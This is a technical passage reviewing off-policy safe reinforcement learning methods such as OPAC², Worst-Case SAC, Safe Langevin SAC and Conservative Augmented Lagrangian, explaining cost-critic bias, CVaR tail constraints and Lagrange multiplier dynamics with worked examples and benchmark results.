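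Heavier penalties are harder to learn from because they can increase the critic's error while reducing the true value. Suppose an action leads to 20 units of gain and 8 contacts, but the critic estimates 8.8 contacts, 10 per cent too many. With a penalty of 1 per contact, the true value is 12 and the error is 0.8, or 7 per cent. Raising the penalty to 2 reduces the true value to 4 and increases the error to 1.6, or 40 per cent.

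Markowitz and colleagues ran their experiments on the most crowded layouts of Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. The robots were Point, Car and Doggo, which has four legs and 12 control dimensions, and the tasks were Goal, Button and Push. They compared two penalties, one twice as large as the other. On Doggo's Button task, for instance, the penalty for each contact was 0.00625 or 0.0125. SAC and TD3 generally failed to reach adequate performance, and the larger penalty reduced their performance further.

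To look for the cause, the OPAC² study compared 24 combinations of robot, task, obstacles and penalty, with five training runs each. For each combination, it divided the change in cost over the first 200,000 steps by the change in gains over the same period. SAC and TD3 usually collected large gains only when they nearly ignored cost. Otherwise, they tended to emphasize cost more than OPAC² did, and they matched its final reward only when their early balance between cost and gains was similar.

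The pattern fits the explanation but does not prove it. The ratio is divided by the early gain, so an agent that learns the task slowly for any other reason also appears to emphasise cost.

Direct measurements of the critics give stronger support. SAC and TD3 underestimated Q on every Point and Car task, compared with the discounted returns the agents obtained, while the results for Doggo varied. An underestimate of a combined value can mean that the critic expects too little gain or too much cost, and the output of a single network doesn't show which. The underestimates of Q are therefore compatible with the cost underestimation that Wu and colleagues later measured in SAC-Lag. Taking the minimum of twin critics lowers the combined value of an action, which may mean expecting more cost, whereas a separate cost critic tends to underestimate cost because the actor favours actions with low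 predicted cost.

### Resetting the networks

Markowitz and colleagues tested two remedies. The simpler one, taken from earlier work on unconstrained learning, is to reinitialise the actor and critics every 200,000 steps while keeping the replay buffer and the learned entropy temperature. The new networks then train on all the stored experience without the old networks' errors.

Resets reduced the critics' errors on transitions held out from training. In many cases SAC and TD3 learned the task only with resets, and even then they often fell short of OPAC². Resetting OPAC² usually made it worse. The researchers attribute this to its critics already being more accurate, so a reset disrupted training for little benefit.

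The main safety drawback of resets is that the new actor has not yet learned about the obstacles, so on a physical robot it would repeat mistakes that the old one had learned to avoid. Markowitz and colleagues warn that resets may be unsuitable where total cost during training matters. They note that another group trained the new networks on stored data after each reset to reduce this problem.

### A policy update that does not follow the critic's slope

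The other remedy changes how the actor learns. In SAC and TD3, the actor's gradient contains the slope of Q with respect to the action, so each update pushes the action towards wherever the critic predicts a higher value. OPAC² instead draws an action a from the current policy and compares it with the policy's average value in that state, V(s), which a second network estimates. The policy gradient is

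E[∇ log π(a|s) · (Q(s, a) − V(s))].

If Q(s, a) is 12 and V(s) is 10, the update makes the action more likely in proportion to the difference of 2. If both estimates are 5 too high, the difference is still 2. The actor isn't trained to search for the untried action with the highest Q-value, so it has fewer chances to exploit an overestimated Q-value. OPAC² needs only one Q network, and its critics had much smaller errors than those of SAC and TD3.

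The method builds on an off-policy actor-critic from 2012 but omits its correction for the difference between old and new policies. It also scales the differences Q − V and adds the entropy bonus to the actor's loss instead of the reward. This placement did better on all the mixed-sign tasks where the two were compared.

On the unconstrained Safety Gym tasks, OPAC² typically performed about as well as the on-policy algorithms PPO and TRPO with 20 to 50 times fewer samples, though the on-policy results come from earlier publications and the conditions were not identical. OPAC² also incurred more cost than SAC and TD3, so its robot was not safer. It earned a higher total because its gains grew by a much larger factor than its costs, which shows a better balance between the two at a given penalty.

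OPAC²'s gradient estimates are probably noisier than SAC's, which matters more when there are no competing terms. On ten DeepMind Control tasks without mixed-sign rewards, OPAC² scored below SAC and about the same as TD3, but it was more likely than either to learn at least something on each task.

### The same comparison under a cost limit

For the constrained version, C-OPAC², Markowitz and colleagues trained separate networks for reward and cost and replaced the fixed penalty with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. They updated λ at every step using the average cost of the most recent epoch. They set the cost limit at half the cost that TRPO had incurred when trained on reward alone. They added the same kind of multiplier and separate reward and cost critics to SAC and TD3.

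All methods reached the target cost, and C-OPAC² earned the highest reward on every task. It matched published on-policy results with roughly 50 times less data. SAC and TD3 again benefited from resets but did not always catch up with C-OPAC².

The costs were similar but the rewards differed, as one would expect when the multiplier is adjusted using measured costs. Such a multiplier keeps the average cost at the target, so errors in the cost critic reduce the reward.

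SAC and TD3 both earned more reward on every task tested when they had two cost critics instead of one, and their costs were similar. Markowitz and colleagues do not state whether they used the minimum, mean or maximum of the two estimates. The result therefore supports adding a second cost critic but doesn't favour any of the three rules. It also doesn't show that the minimum is safe, because a multiplier updated from measured costs can hide a bias in the average estimate.

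The whole comparison also changes several things at once. OPAC² differs from SAC in its policy update, its value network, its entropy bonus and, on some tasks, in how it sets the randomness of its actions. The activation functions also differed, but giving SAC and TD3 the same one as OPAC² made little difference.

### One combined critic or two separate ones

A Lagrangian method could train a single critic on r − λc, as in the unconstrained experiments. Its target would be

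y = r − λc + γQ̄(s′, a′),

so every change in λ changes what the critic has to predict. If λ rises by Δ, the correct value of an action falls by ΔQ_c(s, a), and the critic has to learn this from new targets.

In the earlier example, sprinting has Q_r = 300 and Q_c = 3.4, while trotting has Q_r = 280 and Q_c = 1.4. At λ = 5 their combined values are 283 and 273, so sprinting is better. If λ jumps to 15, the correct values become 249 and 259, so trotting is now better, but the combined critic still predicts 283 and 273. The next target for a speeding step drops by 10 at once, because λ rose by 10 and c = 1. The remaining 24 of sprinting's 34-unit drop comes only as the estimates for later states fall.

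The critic can take a long time to adjust to a new λ. Markowitz and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and move the target network 0.5 per cent of the way towards the critic at each update. With these settings, an error that is the same in every state would take about 14,000 updates to halve, even if the critic fitted its targets perfectly. Such an error does not change the ranking of actions, so the actor recovers sooner than this figure suggests. But if λ keeps changing, the critic's estimates always lag behind. The buffer also has to store r and c separately, or old transitions will keep the penalty that applied when the robot collected them.

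With separate critics, λ enters only the actor's loss, so a new value of λ takes effect immediately. Markowitz and colleagues chose separate critics for this reason. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about rewards with many components, whose weights can change without changing what the component critics must predict. Separate critics also provide an estimate of Q_c, which a single combined value cannot.

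Even with separate critics, a large λ amplifies the cost critic's error in the actor's gradient. An error e_c enters that gradient as λ∇e_c, where ∇ is the slope with respect to the action. In the example, suppose the cost critic predicts that sprinting adds 1.5 units of cost when it actually adds 2. At λ = 1, the error of 0.5 is negligible beside the 20 units of extra reward. At λ = 12, sprinting is actually worse than trotting by 4, but the critics' estimates make it look better by 2. The actor will not switch to trotting until λ exceeds 13.3 instead of 10. Dividing the loss by 1 + λ doesn't correct this.

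Taking the minimum of twin critics separately for each part of the reward creates another problem. MacGlashan and colleagues first tried this in a version of SAC that predicts each part separately, and it did significantly worse than ordinary SAC over eight tasks. With two parts and independent standard normal errors, the sum of the separate minimums is too low by 1.13 on average, while the smaller of the two sums is too low by 0.80. Their improved rule uses all the predictions from the network with the lower weighted total. A further change to reconcile conflicting gradients brought the aggregate score slightly above SAC's.

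Separate minimums fail differently when the second part is a cost that the actor subtracts. The reward and cost estimates are each too low by 0.56, so the bias in Q_r − λQ_c is 0.56(λ − 1). The protection against overestimation therefore disappears at λ = 1, and above that the combined value is overestimated. MacGlashan and colleagues' rule would instead choose the network with the lower Q_r − λQ_c. This lowers the reward estimate by 0.40 and raises the cost estimate by 0.40 at λ = 1, and by 0.18 and 0.54 respectively at λ = 3. As λ grows, the correction shifts towards the cost estimate, and the actor also selects more for errors in that estimate. Applying the rule here is an extrapolation, since their benchmark tasks had no cost limit.

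### What later work found

Gao and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that methods other than SAC-Lag also underestimate cost. They tested CPO (a trust-region method) and a PID Lagrangian method, and compared the predicted costs of various states with the average cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. Both methods consistently and significantly underestimated cost across the environments tested.

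This result complicates the advice of Markowitz and colleagues, who recommend a policy-gradient update whenever rewards have mixed signs, including in constrained learning. CPO also uses a policy gradient and does not follow the gradient of a Q network, yet its cost critic was biased. Avoiding that gradient may reduce the error, as it did for OPAC², but it evidently does not guarantee an unbiased cost estimate. The selection of noisy minimums may not be the only cause, since a critic that lags behind a policy whose cost is rising would also underestimate that cost.

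Later off-policy methods have mostly kept the Q-maximising actor. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Liu and colleagues (2026) both build on SAC and change the cost estimate or add guidance for the actor.

Other recent methods raise the cost estimate only where an error would be dangerous. Gao and colleagues store states in which the agent incurred a cost and add an artificial cost to new states that resemble them. This added cost grows when the critic appears to underestimate costs and shrinks when it appears to overestimate them. Detecting either error requires the costs of trajectories from the current policy, so the method cannot rely on old data alone. In their experiments, it significantly reduced violations during training, with rewards comparable to those of the baselines. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies a similar idea to offline learning by raising cost estimates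 and lowering reward estimates for unsafe actions and for actions unlike those in the dataset.

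## Worst-Case SAC: constraining the expensive tail

Even an unbiased cost critic predicts only the average cost, so SAC-Lag can only hold that average at the limit. In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) proposed Worst-Case SAC, which keeps the structure of SAC-Lag but limits CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction q of outcomes.

### How an average hides costly episodes

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step task. At each step the agent can either move, which earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, or do nothing. With a cost limit of 1.95 per episode, an approximately optimal Lagrangian policy moves with probability 0.9 at each step. Its expected cost is 1.8, but in 81 per cent of episodes it moves twice and exceeds the limit.

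The excess in this task is frequent but tiny, which is less dangerous than a rare, large excess. The Ant policy that stays within its speed limit in nine episodes and exceeds it for 250 steps in the tenth has a mean cost of 25 and a CVaR of 250 at q = 0.1. This is the largest possible ratio between the two at this q, because costs are never negative and CVaR therefore cannot exceed the mean divided by q. With a cost limit of 25, a mean of 2.5 or less guarantees that the worst tenth of episodes averages 25 or less. If the mean is between 2.5 and 25, the worst tenth may or may not meet the limit.

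The multiplier in SAC-Lag does not respond to this difference. If two policies both meet the limit on average cost, training favors the one with more reward, even if its costs vary far more.

### A critic for the mean and the variance

WCSAC assumes, as Kim and Oh's trust-region method does, that the discounted future cost follows a Gaussian distribution. One network then predicts its mean Q_c and another its variance V, and CVaR has a simple formula:

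CVaR_q = Q_c + [φ(Φ⁻¹(q))/q] √V.

φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q. For q = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(q) is −1.28 and φ(−1.28) is 0.1755, so the standard deviation has a weight of 0.1755/0.1 = 1.755. The table applies the formula to an episode cost with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 8.

| Risk level q | Weight on the standard deviation | CVaR |
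|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 16.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 21.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 29.0 |

The policy meets a limit of 25 on average and at q = 0.5, but exceeds it at q = 0.1. To meet the limit there, it would have to lower its mean to 11 or its standard deviation to 5.7. WCSAC itself makes this comparison on the discounted scale, using a limit converted to match.

The replay buffer contains costs but no variances, so the variance network also learns from a bootstrapped target. The variance of a random quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Applied to the cost c now plus the discounted cost later, this gives

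y_V = (c + γQ_c(s′, a′))² + γ²V(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a)².

The first and last terms together measure how much the expected cost varies across possible next states. The middle term adds the randomness that remains after the next state. In the earlier transition where Ant was speeding, c = 1, the critic predicted 3.0, and the target network predicted a further 2.4. If the variance at the next state is 4, the target is 11.40 + 3.92 − 9 = 6.32.

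WCSAC trains the variance network by minimising (√V − √y_V)², which is the part of the 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians that depends on their standard deviations. With a predicted standard deviation of 2, the loss here is (2 − 2.51)² ≈ 0.26. A single target y_V can be negative if the robot reaches an unusually safe state, so an implementation has to avoid taking the square root of a negative number.

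Errors in the critic's estimate of the mean also enter the variance target. In the example, 2.4 of the 6.32 comes from the difference between the critic's prediction of 3.0 and its target of 3.38, which need not reflect any randomness. A critic that lags behind rising costs therefore overestimates the variance for a while, which partly offsets its underestimate of the mean. This offset disappears once Q_c matches its target, even if the target is too low.

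### The changed actor and multiplier updates

CVaR replaces Q_c in two places. The actor minimises the average of

α log π(a|s) − min(Q_r1, Q_r2) + λ CVaR_q(s, a),

and the multiplier minimises the average of λ(d′ − CVaR_q(s, a)), where d′ is the discounted limit. Both averages use replayed states and actions from the current policy.

In the earlier comparison, sprinting had Q_r = 300 and Q_c = 3.4, while trotting had 280 and 1.4, so trotting became better at λ = 10. Suppose the standard deviation of the cost is 2 for sprinting and 0.5 for trotting. At q = 0.1, the CVaRs are 6.9 and 2.3, and trotting becomes better at λ = 4.3. WCSAC also starts raising λ sooner. If Q_c averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the CVaR is 2.9, which exceeds the discounted limit of 2.5, so WCSAC raises λ, while SAC-Lag lowers it because the average is below the limit.

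However, averaging these estimates can understate the CVaR of whole episodes. Suppose half the layouts of a navigation task cost exactly 0 and the other half exactly 40, and the robot can tell from the start which kind it is in. The cost is certain in every state, so each variance is zero and the batch average is 20. With a limit of 25, WCSAC lowers λ even though the worst tenth of episodes cost 40 each. The critic captures only the randomness that follows a given state and action, so it misses the differences between starting layouts.

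### The original experiments

Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC with the Point robot on two Safety Gym navigation tasks. In the simpler one, the goal and a hazard are fixed and the robot starts at a random position. The limit was 15 per episode, and training lasted three million steps with three random seeds. The table shows results from 300 test episodes per algorithm on the simpler task. The number after WCSAC is the risk level q, and CPO is an on-policy trust-region method.

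| Algorithm | Mean cost | Worst half | Worst tenth | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lag | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC-0.9 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC-0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC-0.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lag meets the limit on average cost, but the cost in its worst tenth of episodes is more than twice that in unconstrained SAC's worst tenth. SAC-Lag's 30 worst episodes account for about 99 per cent of its total cost, and the other 270 have an average cost of roughly 0.1. Only WCSAC-0.1 keeps the cost in its worst tenth below 15, and it earns the least reward.

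The results for WCSAC-0.9 are harder to attribute to the tail constraint. At q = 0.9 the formula adds only a fifth of a standard deviation to the mean, so the algorithm should behave much like SAC-Lag, and Yang and colleagues describe the two as close during training. Yet WCSAC-0.9 has less than a third of SAC-Lag's mean cost and twice its reward. With three training runs each, one bad SAC-Lag policy could account for much of this gap. WCSAC-0.5 also stays far below its limit of 15, with a cost of 3.6 in the worst half of episodes.

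### From a Gaussian to quantiles

The costs in this test are far from Gaussian. WCSAC-0.1 incurs almost all its cost in a tenth of its episodes, whereas a Gaussian distribution is symmetric around its mean. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022; *Machine Learning*, 2023 volume) therefore adds a second version of the critic.

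A policy with a cost of 12.3 in nine episodes out of ten and 39 in the tenth has a mean cost of 15 and a standard deviation of 8, as in the first table. The formula gives a CVaR of 29 for q = 0.1, but the true value is 39. The formula can also overestimate CVaR. If one episode in a hundred has a cost of 140 and the rest have zero cost, it gives about 26, but the average over the worst tenth of episodes is 14.

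The new critic, an implicit quantile network (IQN), takes a fraction τ as an additional input and predicts the value that the cumulative cost stays below with probability τ. At τ = 0.9, for example, its loss penalises a prediction that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The targets are again bootstrapped, c + γC_τ′(s′, a′), with τ′ drawn separately from τ. To estimate CVaR, the algorithm averages the predictions for random values of τ between 1 − q and 1.

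Yang and colleagues compared the two critics in an artificial game about spies. The agent chooses a risk a between 0 and 1 for each mission. Each mission's cost averages a, and riskier missions bring more reward on average. In the first version, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is close to Gaussian. In the second, a spy retires after five missions unless the average reward exceeds 0.15. For a constant a, an episode then costs about 5a or 100a, so the cost distribution has two peaks.

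Both critics met the limit in the first version. In the second, the Gaussian critic met it only for q of 0.7 and above, and became increasingly unsafe at stricter levels. The quantile critic met it at every level tested, but became more cautious than necessary as q fell. Yang and colleagues suspect that quantile methods estimate a distribution's spread less accurately than its mean. They also warn that the smoothed Huber loss, which makes training easier, can bias the predicted distribution.

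Yang and colleagues usually give λ a higher learning rate than the networks, because a slow λ does not make the policy safe quickly enough. Zhang and colleagues, however, needed a low rate to avoid instability. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they update λ on replayed states, although the constraint is defined on initial states. They argue that this is reasonable when episodes are long or discounting is strong, because any visited state can then serve as a starting point, and they expect the mismatch to shrink during training.

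### Random outcomes, an ignorant critic and a biased mean

Both critics model aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the environment and the policy. They do not measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. Suppose a corridor always incurs a cost of 40, but the replay buffer contains no visits to it. The true variance is zero, so even a perfect variance network would predict zero there. The predicted mean is a guess that more data would correct. Disagreement among an ensemble of cost critics can reveal this epistemic uncertainty.

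If the critic underestimates the mean cost, its CVaR estimate will also be too low. Suppose the true episode cost has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 8, so its CVaR at q = 0.1 is 34. A critic that underestimates the mean by 10 estimates the CVaR as 24, so with a limit of 25, λ falls even though the true CVaR is above the limit. As in SAC-Lag, a constant underestimate of b leaves the constrained quantity b above the limit, but here that quantity is the CVaR. Because the mean is 14 below the CVaR, the average cost stays within the limit if b is less than 14. WCSAC therefore tolerates a moderate bias if the aim is only to control the average.

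The actor can also exploit errors in the variance, since it is now trained to choose actions whose predicted mean and spread are both low. At q = 0.1, underestimating the standard deviation by 1 lowers the estimated tail cost by 1.755.

*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) attributes unstable multipliers in earlier off-policy methods to inaccurate cost estimates. A multiplier driven by a predicted CVaR still depends on such estimates. In *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, Kim (2023) reduced the bias in a trust-region method by using targets that combine several steps of data.

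WCSAC also has difficulty when costs are rare. In *GIN*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied it to simulated city driving, where a car incurs a cost only when it collides. They note that such sparse costs shrink the predicted variance, which moves CVaR closer to the mean, and that WCSAC becomes too pessimistic at strict risk levels. To address this, they predicted the movements of other vehicles and added costs for likely collisions, giving the critic more to learn from.

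In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) add the cost incurred so far to the state and subtract a penalty from the reward once the total passes the limit, so they don't need to estimate future cost separately. In one version the penalty is proportional to the excess, so an episode with 250 violations and a limit of 25 is penalized for 225 of them. This bounds the average excess over the limit, which is related to CVaR but not the same.

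### Safe Langevin SAC

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, from February 2026, keeps a quantile critic for the actor but takes the multiplier's signal from completed episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(CVaR_q of recent episode costs − d)).

The reason is that WCSAC's penalty stays too small if its critic underestimates the tail early in training, as described above. If nine recent episodes have zero cost and one has a cost of 200, the mean is 20, but the CVaR at q = 0.5 is 40. With a limit of 25, a multiplier based on the mean falls, while one based on CVaR rises. Whole-episode costs also reflect the differences between layouts that per-state estimates miss. The actor still relies on the critic to judge which actions lead to high-cost episodes.

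The method's other main change is to train three pairs of reward critics with random noise in their weight updates (Langevin dynamics), which keeps the critics different from one another. The cost critic's updates have no added noise because the noise made the quantile estimates unstable.

The paper proves that the error in CVaR is at most δ/√q, where δ is the root mean squared error of the predicted quantiles. The bound is 1.4δ at q = 0.5 and 3.2δ at q = 0.1, so estimates for smaller tails can be less reliable. The researchers consider δ small because the critic's training loss falls quickly. But that loss compares the critic with its own bootstrapped targets, so it can be low even when the critic and its targets are both wrong.

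In tests with five seeds, the method had the lowest mean cost on seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including a tie with WCSAC at zero on HalfCheetah. Its mean cost was below 25 on all ten. On Ant, its return was 3,104 at a cost of 3.6, compared with 1,707 at 13.7 for SAC-Lag. The three tasks where it did not have the lowest cost were all navigation tasks. On one of them, PointGoal1, its return was 11.0 at a cost of 16.9, compared with 15.0 at 20.0 for SAC-Lag and 5.5 at 3.2 for WCSAC.

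These are mean costs, although the method constrains the average of the worst half. Dividing the mean by 0.1 gives an upper bound on the average of the worst tenth. This bound is below 25 on HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Swimmer, but 125 on Hopper, where the mean was 12.5. One would also expect a lower mean from any multiplier that enforces a stricter limit. In a comparison of risk levels, smaller values of q lowered the average cost, with competitive reward. No method met the limit of 0.1 per episode in a driving simulator.

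### When the tail can be controlled

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, using its mean action, and called it tail-safe if the ten highest-cost episodes had an average cost of no more than 25.

None of the policies first tested on three navigation tasks was tail-safe. On PointGoal1, SAC-Lag earned a return of 25.4, but its mean cost of 48 and worst-tenth cost of 116 both exceeded the limits. CPO met the average limit with a mean cost of 19, but its worst-tenth cost was 139 and its return was only 2.9.

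Stricter constraints did not help on PointGoal1. Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches: learned estimates of whether a state is still safe, adding the remaining budget to the state, a multiplier driven by the tail of recent episodes, and a quantile critic like those above. As the penalties grew, reward fell towards zero while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130. The tail-driven multiplier used only the last ten episodes, so its CVaR at q = 0.1 was the cost of the worst one. This noisy signal may partly explain why that method failed, but it doesn't explain why all four did.

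Results were better on the velocity tasks. The paper's controller, OQ-SAC, adapts the exploration method ORAC and combines a quantile critic with a fixed λ for each task. Every training run was tail-safe on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, as were four of five on Walker2d. But the tail estimate wasn't necessary on HalfCheetah or Hopper, where a version that penalised the mean cost was just as safe. That version earned more reward on Hopper (1,246 compared with 877 for the full method). In single runs on HalfCheetah and Hopper, SAC-Lag also became tail-safe when trained with a cost limit of 10 or 5 instead of 25.

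They also retested WCSAC with a Gaussian critic and q = 0.1. It was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Ant, with rewards of 2,756 and −683, but on Hopper the cost in the worst tenth was 180. However, they fixed λ at 5, while OQ-SAC used values from 20 to 30. Because the fixed λ prevented WCSAC from raising its penalty in response to the violations, the retest evaluates the Gaussian critic more than the complete algorithm.

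One SAC-Lag policy on HalfCheetah complicates the earlier inference that each trained policy there either stays within the cost limit or behaves as if there were none. Its episodes fell into a low-cost and a high-cost group, with 85 of 200 having a cost above 250. A test of three episodes would include no high-cost episodes about one time in five.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail control depends on how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in all HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5 per cent of Walker2d episodes, with median rewards above 2,900. On PointButton1, only 7 per cent of episodes stayed within the limit, and on PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost no reward.

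They tested this idea by changing the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one training run per setting:

| Hazards | Reward | Episodes within the limit | Worst-tenth cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The two-hazard result shows that frequent safe episodes are not enough if the remaining ones have very high costs. No setting was tail-safe, but λ stayed at 0.06 throughout, so a larger penalty might have worked with a single hazard.

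Tail control may still be possible in navigation. Tetteh and Fleming point out that at least one method controlled the tail on every velocity task and none did on any navigation task, so other differences between the two families could be responsible. Training length is one candidate, since they trained for one million steps, whereas Yang and colleagues and the OmniSafe developers used three million for navigation. The cost measure matters too. WCSAC's mean cost of 3.2 on PointGoal1 in the Safe Langevin SAC tests implies a worst-tenth cost of at most 32, much closer to the limit than anything Tetteh and Fleming found on that task. But those tests measured cost by how deep the robot entered a hazard, while Tetteh and Fleming counted each step with a violation.

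## Conservative Augmented Lagrangian: correcting underestimated cost

Worst-Case SAC tolerates a moderate underestimate of cost but does not correct it. Wu and colleagues measured the underestimate in SAC-Lag and then designed Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), a variant of SAC, to counter it. CAL adds a safety margin to the cost estimate and makes the penalty on cost respond faster.

### How far SAC-Lag underestimates cost

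During training, Wu and colleagues ran the current SAC-Lag policy for 100 test episodes, averaged the discounted costs, and compared this average with the cost critic's estimate. On both tasks they show, the estimate was far too low and the policy violated its cost limit.

An average over 100 episodes is precise enough for this purpose. If the discounted cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 2, the average has a standard error of 0.2, which is less than a tenth of a discounted limit of 2.5. The test episodes measure cost from the first state onwards, so the critic's estimate is strictly comparable only if it is also computed at first states.

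Wu and colleagues attribute the bias to the selection effect described earlier, in which the actor favors actions with low estimated cost. They add that off-policy learning worsens the bias, because a critic trained on old data has larger errors for the actor to exploit.

### An ensemble of critics with a safety margin

CAL's first repair replaces the single cost critic with an ensemble of E critics, four on the velocity tasks and six on the navigation tasks. The critics have the same architecture and learn from the same data, and only their initial weights differ. CAL then uses an upper confidence bound (UCB),

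Q_c^UCB = mean of the E estimates + k × their standard deviation.

Suppose four critics predict costs of 2.0, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.2 for an action. Their mean is 2.5 and their standard deviation is 0.46, so the bound is 2.73 for k = 0.5 and 3.42 for k = 2. If these were also the batch averages and the discounted limit were 2.5, using the mean would leave λ unchanged, while using either bound would raise it.

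Because this standard deviation reflects a lack of data rather than random outcomes, the actor learns to avoid unfamiliar actions as well as actions with high predicted costs. Wu and colleagues found that the learned variance in Worst-Case SAC was less stable in practice than the spread of an ensemble, and they suggest this is one reason Worst-Case SAC did worse in their tests.

The actor's loss and the update of λ use the bound, but the critics' targets do not. Each critic bootstraps from its own target network, so the margin does not accumulate from step to step. However, any bias already in the targets remains, so the margin has to be large enough to cover it.

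The earlier example of ten equally good actions shows roughly how large that is. Each critic's estimate of each action again has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, and the actor picks the action with the lowest bound. The table shows the approximate average error of the chosen bound for four critics. In the last column, the errors of any two critics have a correlation of 0.75.

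| k | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.77 | −1.39 |
| 0.5 | −0.41 | −1.19 |
| 1 | −0.12 | −1.01 |
| 2 | +0.37 | −0.68 |

A k slightly above 1 removes the bias if the critics' errors are independent. Even k = 2 leaves the cost well underestimated when the errors are correlated, because the margin depends only on the part of the error that the critics do not share. For example, if all the critics predict 1.5 for an action that costs 3, their standard deviation is zero, so the margin is zero and the estimate stays at 1.5 for any k.

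Critics trained on the same data are likely to share many of their errors. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* identifies a similar weakness as the main limitation of its ensemble, whose critics learn from a mixture of one another's predictions. It suggests adding a different fixed random function to each critic, or finding another way to make their predictions differ more for unfamiliar actions.

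A margin that is too large reduces reward. If the critics' mean is accurate and they disagree by 0.4, a k of 0.5 requires the mean to stay below 2.3 instead of 2.5, or about 23 speeding steps per episode instead of 25. A k of 2 lowers the limit to about 17 steps. Tuning k cannot keep the margin at a chosen size, because the disagreement changes throughout training. Wu and colleagues therefore looked for a way to reduce the disagreement itself.

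### A penalty weight that reacts at once

The second repair, the augmented Lagrangian, is an older technique from constrained optimisation. The ordinary Lagrangian subtracts λ(Q_c − d) from the reward, and the augmented version also subtracts a quadratic term:

λ(Q_c^UCB − d) + (κ/2)(Q_c^UCB − d)²,

where Q_c^UCB now stands for the average bound over a batch and κ > 0 sets the strength of the new term. This combined penalty is lowest at Q_c^UCB = d − λ/κ. Below that point it would rise again and punish the policy for being too safe, so CAL drops the penalty there and maximises reward alone.

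For the actor, all of this amounts to replacing λ with an effective multiplier, the slope of the combined penalty:

λ̃ = max{0, λ − κ(d − Q_c^UCB)}.

With λ = 0.8, κ = 0.5 and d = 2.5, a bound of 3.5 gives an effective multiplier of 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, so cost immediately gets more weight in the actor's update, before λ grows. A bound of 1.5 gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the update can favor reward again although λ is still high. The penalty disappears at a bound of 0.9 or less.

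The formula is closely related to the PID multiplier. λ accumulates past violations, like the integral term, and κ times the current violation is a proportional term, but CAL has no derivative term. The larger difference is that OmniSafe's PID variants measure the violation in completed episodes, whereas CAL estimates it with the critics, so both λ and λ̃ depend on the critics' accuracy. Without the safety margin, a faster response to a biased estimate would still enforce the wrong limit.

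CAL also has the problem of old states, because its published pseudo-code averages the bound over a replay batch. The quadratic term therefore depends on the costs of states that earlier policies visited, and can wrongly raise or lower the penalty.

### Why the quadratic term damps oscillation

A small example, which is an illustration and not an experiment, shows the effect. A policy has one parameter x, and both its reward and its cost equal x. The policy and the multiplier change continuously at rates

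ẋ = 1 − λ − κ(x − d) and λ̇ = x − d,

where the dot means the rate of change over time. The solution is x = d and λ = 1. With κ = 0, x and λ circle around this point forever, like a frictionless pendulum, and one full swing takes 6.3 units of time. With κ = 0.5, each swing is only a fifth as large as the one before. At κ = 2 the oscillation is gone. A κ of 10 also prevents it, but λ then needs about seven units of time to cover half the distance to its final value.

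Wu and colleagues prove a local version of this for general policies, adapting a result of Platt and Barr from 1987. They define an "energy" that adds up the squared speeds at which the policy's parameters and λ change, each multiplied by one half in the proof. Let f be the expected reward estimate and g the amount by which the cost bound exceeds the limit. With the cost at its limit, the energy changes at the rate −π̇ᵀAπ̇, where

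A = −∇²f + λ̃∇²g + κ∇g∇gᵀ.

The first two terms describe the curvature of reward and cost and can have either sign. The third acts as friction against any change in the policy that alters its cost. If κ is large enough, A is positive definite near a local optimum, so the energy falls and both updates slow down. (The paper writes the equation for λ̇ with the wrong sign, but the proof works with the correct one.)

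The assumptions limit what this means in practice:

- The result applies only near a local optimum, and the proof gives no size for that neighbourhood. It doesn't show that the policy gets there, or that the local optimum is a good one.
- κ has to exceed a threshold that depends on the unknown curvature, so users have to find it by trial.
- Time is continuous. Real training takes finite steps, and a large κ can make those steps overshoot.
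- Strict complementarity must hold, which means that at an optimum where the cost equals the limit, the multiplier is positive. The proof also needs a condition on curvature that makes the optimum locally unique.

The proof also treats the reward and cost estimates as fixed functions of the policy, whereas in training the critics change along with it.

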